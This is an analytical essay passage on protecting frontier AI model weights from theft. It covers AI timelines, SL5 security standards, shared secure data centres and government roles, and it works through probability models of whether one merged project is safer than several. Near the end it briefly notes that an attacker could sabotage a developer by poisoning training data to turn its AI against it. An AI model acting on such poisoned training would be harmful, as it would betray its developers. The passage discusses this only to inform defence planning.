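The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, but AI that makes this level of security necessary may come sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work without it. The forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress.

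Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guesses that AI causes around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

This is weak evidence for a precise date. METR estimates a total speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times, and less than three months earlier, a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model. The forecast changed a lot in that time and could change again. But the group used several methods, with central estimates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, and even the latest of these would leave the task force very little time.

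Anthropic also considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in AI, weapons development and other sensitive fields as soon as early 2027. Anthropic may be tempted to exaggerate because it sells AI, but it can also observe how its unreleased models perform.

| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate or greatly speed up top research teams | Early 2027 at the soonest | Anthropic |
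| Anthropic completes most of its current list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Anthropic |
| AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Some time in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| First tamper-resistant GPUs ship | End of 2028 | Design starts now and takes two years |
| A new shielded site opens | Early 2029 | Construction starts in early 2027 and takes two years |
| Developers can switch to SL5 | 2028 or 2029, plus about six months | Thiergart and colleagues |

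On these dates, AI that can replace top researchers would exist for one to two years before the first new shielded site opened. The Institute for Security and Technology writes that, on the default path, SL5 will probably come after automated AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect that, if a company trains such an AI soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the weights.

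AI may also speed up security research. If that work went 1.7 times as fast, a two-year software project would take about 14 months. This should help with proofs, rewrites and finding flaws, but construction and chip manufacturing would still take about as long. The most promising options for 2027 are therefore probably software, outflow limits and careful use of existing enclaves.

Sites that only run finished models could come sooner, since RAND's design for them doesn't depend on new inventions. But in August 2026 RAND was still urging others to start on detailed design and prototypes, so the first site was some way off. These sites would also have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access, so they would suit emergency services and the military much better than researchers who often change their code.

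A deliberate slowdown would give security research more time. Lifland and colleagues want one, ideally starting with a pause across the industry. Anthropic plans to publish, by 15 January 2027, options for governments to limit the pace of AI development. A company would still have to guard its existing models during a pause, because a thief who ignored the pause could continue development from a stolen copy.

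Research that arrives late would still be useful, because developers will presumably keep making more valuable models after 2027, and each one will need protection. But developers can't recover a model that has already been stolen, and they can't assume a network is clean because they recently adopted strong security, since a spy who got in earlier may still be there.

### Standards as a way to share

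An open standard is the cheapest way to spread a research result, though developers still have to pay for any chips and guards they need. It saves developers some design work and lets suppliers make one product that meets the standard instead of a different one for each customer.

One session at a July 2026 workshop covered several candidates, according to the agenda from NIST (2026): the SL5 draft, an SL3 standard from RAND, a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST's own analysis. The next day, the SL5 Task Force presented "AI705", which adapts the US rules for rooms that handle classified information to AI data centres.

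These projects suit different companies. RAND's SL3 standard covers the level of security that the leading developers have roughly reached, so it could help others catch up soon. The SL5 draft is for companies that expect a state to make attacking them its top priority. NIST's draft offers basic recommendations for any AI data centre. A small developer may have to read all of them and satisfy auditors with slightly different requirements. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that overlapping rules already slow construction and favour large firms. Some people work on several of the projects, which should help. Bennett Tomlinson, for example, co-wrote NIST's draft and also presented the CAISI framework.

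Another advantage of the SL5 draft is that future users helped write it. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among many others. Being thanked doesn't commit anyone to the result, but people who have spent months arguing over a rule know why it is there, and they can take that knowledge back to companies that otherwise share very little with one another.

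A voluntary standard may later become a requirement. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that earlier NIST publications became conditions for government contracts. IAPS would welcome this. It wants a standard that starts with current good practice and adds protection against attacks by states in later phases. Governments could write the standard into purchasing and export rules, and companies could use it to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are.

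### Renting a secure site

Small developers can't afford their own SL5 building, but they might be able to rent part of one. In the earlier worked example, preparing secure sites cost $1 billion for a project with a $10 billion computing budget. A developer with a $500 million computing budget couldn't pay that. If it rented a twentieth of the space and paid a twentieth of the cost, it would spend $50 million, or 10% of its computing budget, the same proportion as the large project.

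Companies are starting to build something like this for the government. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, is working with Leidos, a large defence contractor, to run its cloud inside data centres approved for secret intelligence work. The customers are American intelligence and defence agencies, not rival AI developers. But a supplier that has learned to build and staff such a site could sell the same skills to private companies, unless secrecy rules prevented it.

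Developers that share a provider's infrastructure would have to trust the provider and guard against its other customers. Secure enclaves help with both problems, but they don't protect against someone who can physically tamper with the hardware. Switching providers would also be difficult, since a developer may have designed its key-management service, signing procedures and staff rules around one provider. Developers depend on chip makers in the same way, because so few companies make the chips. A good standard would specify what an attestation has to prove without requiring a particular company's chip.

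The government would own the full-scale sites that Nevo proposes, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Several developers could share guards, shielding and inspections, the costs that published research does least to reduce. Nevo thinks nobody is likely to build a highly secure AI data centre without government support.

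Developers that kept their models in a government-owned building would depend on whoever is in office. In September 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's fast-tracked plan to stop using Anthropic for classified work. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer rather than its landlord, but a developer might still hesitate to house its most valuable model with a government it could fall out with. Long leases and an independent operator would reduce the risk, but a government can usually get out of a contract by invoking national security.

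Releasing government techniques would leave developers more independent, because each could use them in its own buildings. Nevo suggests small-business grants to turn the techniques into products, and public test facilities where specialists try to break AI hardware. All developers would benefit from a test facility even if the government never declassified its best methods, since they would at least learn which products had failed.

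### What companies and the state would have to do

Sharing a protection doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for RAND by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), reviews security rules in other industries and then proposes four governance models for AI. The ratings in the table are the paper's own.

| Model | What companies do | What the state does | Security achieved | Burden on companies |
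|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | Register high-risk models, report on risks every quarter, and accept inspections and test attacks | Passes a law, creates a new institute, and can fine companies or halt their operations | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Meet rules that depend on how sensitive the work is, and pass outside audits | Writes the rules into its purchasing and withdraws approval from companies that break them | Medium | Medium |
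| Certification by industry | Form a consortium, agree on standards and pass outside audits | Very little | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Choose their own protections and work with the government where it suits them | Shares intelligence, and offers test attacks and staff vetting | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues think only the first model could set a standard high enough to stop attacks by states, but it would cost the industry the most. The second works only on companies that want federal business. If a developer lost that business or never sought it, the government would have no leverage over its security.

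The fourth model scores lowest on security, but it most directly makes security cheaper. When the NSA attacks a company's systems and explains what it found, or an agency checks a job applicant against secret files, the company gets something it couldn't produce itself no matter how much it spent. A government could combine these services with a legal standard. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of AI companies as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. It would be odd for the government to take on that responsibility without offering any help.

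Strict rules can hurt small firms, because an audit costs about the same whether a company has 50 employees or 5,000. Mitch and colleagues therefore recommend matching the requirements to a company's risk and resources. Their legal standard would cover only high-risk developers, which spares a start-up this expense until it trains a frontier model. The start-up then suddenly needs security that its larger rivals took years to build, and this is when rented sites and ready-made designs would help most.

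### Secrets, cartels and foreigners

Some results lose their value if they are published. A list of unpatched flaws or the exact threshold that sets off an alarm helps attackers more than defenders. Designs can be safer to publish. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows how a system works and tried to keep only the keys secret, which lets outsiders look for mistakes. The enclave design and the SL5 draft fit this approach well. If an anti-tamper coating's strength depends on attackers not knowing how it works, the government may prefer to license it to a few chip makers.

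Competition law is less of an obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to break the law. A 1993 statute also limits damages against joint research ventures that register with the government. The legal risk is greater when rivals agree on how to do business. If the largest developers agreed not to buy chips without tamper protection, a small chip maker might well sue. It would be safer for the developers to ask a standards body to write the requirement and then each decide alone what to buy.

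American programmes could leave out developers elsewhere. Mistral in France can read a NIST standard and buy the same NVIDIA chips, but it can't expect the NSA to vet its engineers or the Pentagon to license its anti-tamper methods. IAPS addresses its recommendations to Western nations, partly because limits on energy and permits will push many new data centres outside the West, where it thinks they will be especially vulnerable. Other countries also have material to share. At the NIST workshop, a speaker from the University of Bristol described how a leading AI supercomputer was adopting a security framework from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

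Published research would also reach Chinese companies. This makes little difference for now, since multipliercg notes that most of the frontier Chinese models known to outsiders are openly available, so nobody needs to steal them. If those companies stop releasing their best models, better security would also protect those models from American spies. Some officials in Washington may see that as a reason to classify the research, but classifying it would also keep it from the smaller American and European developers who need it most.

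## Whether cheaper security lets several projects be as safe as one

Even if new protections reached every developer, three well-defended projects would still give a spy three places to try. Written out in full, the argument about cheaper security in Forethought's essay on a single Western AGI project has four steps:

1. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, so its weights would be harder to steal, other things being equal.
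2. Research could lower the cost of strong security.
3. Several projects could then afford strong security.
4. Security would therefore no longer decide the case for a single project.

The essay, which Forethought calls a rough research note, says a merger would probably make the weights harder to steal but would also give attackers a stronger motive, and that it is unclear which effect is larger. It predicts that a merger would do more to keep models from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skills to steal from a well-defended project and would try harder if the US merged its projects.

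Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. But they list security first among the ways they could be wrong, since one project might be able to protect itself well enough when several could not. They see no reason in principle why the US government couldn't secure several projects, but add that they aren't security experts.

### How much harder one project would be to rob

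A merged project would almost certainly have more money for security than any of the companies it combined. Whether it would have less to defend depends on how large it grew. One of the Forethought essay's authors, replying to a reader, imagines the government merging three companies of 100 employees each to beat China, spending far more than they did, and ending up with 1,000 employees. If each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking something important, as in the earlier example, the three companies together have a 26% chance of at least one leak a year, and the merged project has a 63% chance.

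The reader objected that this compares a small programme with a large one. With the same total resources, a single project would have less to check, such as one set of software libraries instead of three. That is a fair point about merging itself, but a government that merged the developers to beat China would probably also change the budget.

A single project might not be in one place. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project run by a coalition of democracies, and suggests nine founding countries. According to the proposal, a monopoly on developing AGI should make the weights easier to secure, but involving more countries could make it harder. The data centres would be spread across the founding countries, with half of them in the US. If feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders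 would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. A thief who broke into one country's store would get nothing useful. But the project would still have to decrypt the weights somewhere to use them, unless homomorphic encryption became fast enough.

A government-run project can still be insecure. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the US should centralise development, but warns that a careless or insecure government project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. The proposed safeguards include a plan for responding if someone steals the model's weights.

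### Whether several projects would reach strong security

Step 3 assumes that experts know what strong security requires and that cost is the only obstacle. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND study behind the security levels, found much less agreement among experts about what is required. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes the range of opinion. Some experts thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

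The case for cheaper security is strongest if the known measures are good enough but too expensive for most developers. If the optimists are right, several developers are already close to adequate security and have less to gain from lower costs. If the pessimists are right, even a single project wouldn't be safe, and making the known measures cheaper wouldn't protect anyone against a state attacker.

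Several projects may have one advantage in software. According to the same post, popular programs tend to have fewer undiscovered flaws than new internal tools because more users have run into their problems. Three companies that tested and repaired the same tools would benefit from this more than a secretive single project that wrote its own. Companies can work on common designs through the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart described in 2025 as a cross-industry group of about 40 people.

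Companies that can afford strong security may still not buy it. A government mandate might not solve this, because such standards might be hard to audit, as Forethought acknowledges in a footnote to its essay. The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that it sets no penalties.

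The government could also provide the protection itself. A co-author of the Forethought essay expects that the government could give SL4, and maybe SL5, protection to between two and five projects. The co-author didn't say what this would cost, and the government hasn't yet done it for even one project.

### The weakest link

Several readers doubted that good security at each project would be enough. One wrote that "the overall security ends up being that of the weakest link". In another reader's example, which used invented numbers, a spy has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project, but only a 33% chance against each of three because the spy has to divide the effort. The chance of stealing from at least one of the three is then 70%.

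In general, if each of *n* projects has a yearly risk *p* of theft, and the risks are independent, the chance that thieves rob at least one project in a year is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If three projects each have a 10% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. To match the 10% risk of a single project, each of the three would have to cut its own risk to 1 − 0.9^(1/3), or about 3.5%.

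| Number of projects | Chance of at least one theft if each has a 10% risk | Risk each can have if the total is to stay at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 47% | 1.7% |

In a later exchange, someone who appears to be one of the essay's authors still preferred two projects to one, but also two to six. They cited growing worry about racing, but the table supports the same preference.

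Several projects would still be less safe than one if security became cheaper, because a single project could buy it too. If a breakthrough cut each project's risk from 10% to 1%, the combined risk of three projects would fall from about 27% to about 3%. That is still about three times the risk of a single project, but the difference would shrink from 17 percentage points to two.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much risk a government will accept. In reply to the weakest-link objection, one co-author argued that several projects only have to be secure enough, even if they are less secure than one. A government that would tolerate a 5% yearly chance of theft should reject both arrangements before the breakthrough and could accept either afterwards. If it would tolerate only 2%, it would still need a single project after the breakthrough.

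Projects would also differ in how careful they were. If three projects had yearly theft risks of 2%, 5% and 20%, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 25.5%, hardly more than the 24.6% if all three had the average risk of 9%. But a spy who had time for only one operation and could tell which project was weakest would succeed 20% of the time instead of 9%.

Making the best-protected project perfectly secure would lower the overall chance only from 25.5% to 24%, while halving the risk at the weakest would lower it to 16%. A cheap protection therefore helps most at the company that would otherwise have bought the least protection. This is a strong reason to publish security research instead of leaving it with the developer that paid for it.

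### Shared flaws and heavier attacks

The 27% figure is correct only if the projects' risks are independent, and they aren't, because the projects buy chips from the same few makers and use much of the same software. If a single shared flaw accounted for all the risk, the chance of at least one theft would be 10%, as in the earlier example of a shared enclave design.

A mixture is more realistic. If half of each project's 10% risk comes from a common component and half from its own mistakes, the chance that thieves rob at least one project is about 19%. The chance that they rob all three is about 5%, compared with 0.1% for independent risks. The average number of projects robbed each year is 0.3 in every case, so sharing a component makes thefts less frequent but more likely to affect several projects at once.

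This assumes that a thief who finds the shared flaw uses it everywhere before anyone notices. If the first victim detects the break-in and warns the other projects within hours, they may escape the same attack. Agreements to share warnings cost little and would let several projects keep more of the benefit of a shared design.

Attackers will also concentrate their attempts if there is only one target. Suppose a state can make three serious attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success. Its chance of at least one success is 27% whether it spreads the attempts over three projects or aims them all at one. A merger therefore reduces the risk only if it makes each attempt less likely to work. If the merged project's better defences halve the chance to 5%, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds falls to 14%, and the state would need about six attempts to bring it back to 27%.

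It isn't clear that a state would have to divide its effort. The distillation campaigns described earlier targeted models from four developers (Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok), according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). But distillation is much easier to repeat than a break-in, and even a large state might struggle to assemble three teams of the size and skill that the SL5 draft plans for.

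Forethought's researchers expect a merger to provoke earlier and heavier attacks, leaving less time to build defences. A reader replied that an early theft matters less because the stolen model is weaker. One of the researchers agreed this was possible but wasn't confident that strong security would be in place before the models became dangerous.

Some of the extra motive to steal from a merged project would come from its having a better model, and a state would have much the same reason to steal from separate companies once they built equally good ones. The rest would come from the merger itself, which would show China how much the US thought was at stake. In 2026, Forethought proposed reducing the motive by giving countries outside the project equity in it and cheap access to its models, on condition that they stop training their own frontier models.

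### Any theft, or theft of the best model

People who fear that terrorists will get hold of a dangerous model want to prevent any theft, while those who mainly want to stay ahead of China care most about the best model. These goals can favour different arrangements.

Suppose the leading project has a 3% yearly risk of theft, the second 10% and the third 20%, while a single merged project would have 10%. The chance that thieves steal from at least one of the three is 30%, so the merged project is much better at preventing any theft. But the best model is safer with three separate projects, because the leading project's risk is only 3%.

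That comparison makes separate projects look safer than they are if the leader's rivals are close behind. The Apollo Research member thinks that if AGI comes soon, other Western and perhaps Chinese groups will probably build it less than a year after the first. Securing only the leader would then buy little time, and a thief might settle for the second-best model.

One way to allow for this is to count how many months of progress a thief gains. Suppose the thief's best model is 12 months behind the leader's, and the other two projects' models are four and eight months behind the leader's. Stealing the leader's model gains the thief 12 months, the second project's eight, and the third's four. If the yearly risks of theft are 3%, 10% and 20%, and only the best model stolen counts, the thief gains 1.8 months in an average year, compared with 1.2 from the merged project. The three projects lose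 more on this measure even though their best model is better protected.

The table shows how low each project's risk must be for three equally secure projects to be as safe together as a single project that would have a 10% risk under ordinary attack.

| What the comparison assumes | Yearly risk each of the three can have |
|---|---|
| Preventing any theft, with independent risks | 3.5% |
| Preventing any theft, with half of each project's risk in a common component | 5.1% |
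| Limiting the months a thief gains, with independent risks | 5.2% |
| Preventing any theft, when heavier attack doubles the single project's risk to 20% | 7.2% |
| Preventing any theft, with all the risk in a common component | 10% |
| Preventing theft of the best model only | 10% for the leader, any level for the others |

In these examples, each of the three projects needs to cut its risk by at most a factor of three for them to be as safe together as one project. That is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, since nobody knows within a factor of three how likely a state is to steal from any of these companies.

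Imperfect security may also keep a model from terrorists even when it fails to protect the developer's lead over China. A developer might stop criminals but not major states, and a state that steals a model has reason to guard it from others. The Apollo Research member makes this point but doesn't think it is enough. If several companies with weak security all have AGI, the member expects it to spread and probably end in catastrophe. The member sees strong US government intervention as the only likely way to prevent this. The government would either run its own project or join forces with one company and stop the rest.

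That is a serious argument for a single project, but it depends on the companies' security staying weak. It also rests on a separate concern about later developers, since even perfect protection at the three leading companies wouldn't stop a careless fourth from building the same thing a year later.

Having several projects helps against an attacker who wants to delay Western AI development. If three projects each have an independent 10% chance of being knocked out, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. This advantage disappears if the attacker wants to turn an AI against its developer, because one success could be enough for a catastrophe. The Apollo Research member thinks this kind of sabotage would be much easier than stealing weights. A developer can tightly limit what leaves its network but has to let in large amounts of training data.

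### Whether secure weights encourage racing

Better protection could also make countries and companies race harder to build AGI. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, argues that if the loser can steal the winner's model, winning gives only a brief lead and losing is not so bad. Secure weights make winning more valuable and losing worse, so both sides have more reason to hurry.

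Suppose racing raises a country's chance of winning by *d*, a lasting lead is worth *V*, the chance of keeping the lead from thieves is *k*, and the extra danger from hurrying costs *C*. Racing pays if

*d* × *V* × *k* > *C*

Suppose *V* is 100, *d* is 20% and *C* is 12 (all invented numbers). If the winner has a 50% chance of keeping its lead, racing is worth 10, which is less than *C*, so it isn't worthwhile. Better security that raises that chance to 90% would make racing worthwhile, because its value would rise to 18.

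*Hot Take*, another forum post, considers the idea at its two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would make money from training one, and only a philanthropist would pay for AGI. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else. But the post calls it a puzzle that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build AGI, even though states could almost certainly steal its models.

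Part of the answer is probably that the developer loses few customers after such a theft, so investors can ignore it. If so, better security would have little effect on how fast companies race for profit. It could matter more to governments, because a rival's stolen copy cancels much of their advantage. The post adds that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse.

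The usual reply is that a country with a secure lead can slow down with less risk of losing. In the example, racing raises the chance of winning by 20%. A country that is safely ahead will probably win anyway, so racing might add only 10%. At *k* = 90%, racing is then worth 9, which is no longer enough to justify it. Forethought expects this effect to be the stronger one, but calls it a complicated empirical question. It also notes that each side's decision depends on how large it believes the lead to be. A government that wrongly thinks China can still steal its models will keep racing.

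Securing model weights may not be enough to protect a country's lead, either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a country could also lose much of its lead through operations less ambitious than stealing weights. Theft of algorithmic insights is an obvious example. The paper says AI might help developers reliably prevent cyberattacks, but that this depends on whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

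Gan's paper presents an economic model of competing AI developers that offers some support for the worry about racing. In its main example, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. A common rule designed for their joint interest would stretch this to 69 months. If every developer published its findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace without a rule, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research added.

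If theft were universal and instant, it would have a similar effect, though Gan doesn't discuss theft. Real theft is secret and usually benefits only the thief, who can then race from a better starting point. The model's figures also depend heavily on assumptions, since Gan set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose to race at the assumed speed.

Gan also finds that each developer races harder when there are more of them, and that if just one slows down, the others only partly match it. So even if no foreign state can steal its weights, a leading American company has little room for caution when another American company is four months behind. A single project could use its whole lead over China to be cautious. In its 2026 proposal, Forethought considers this one of the main benefits of a monopoly, since being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be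 hugely valuable. Cheaper security can't give several companies the same freedom, though a common rule on speed could.

The effect on racing also depends on when the protection arrives. Suppose a company with weak security trains a model that makes AI research ten times faster, and a rival state steals it. The government then secures the company. The two countries now have the same model and strong reason to hurry, and the new security protects only later models. If the protection had been ready before the theft, the company would have kept its lead and could have used some of it to make the next model safe.
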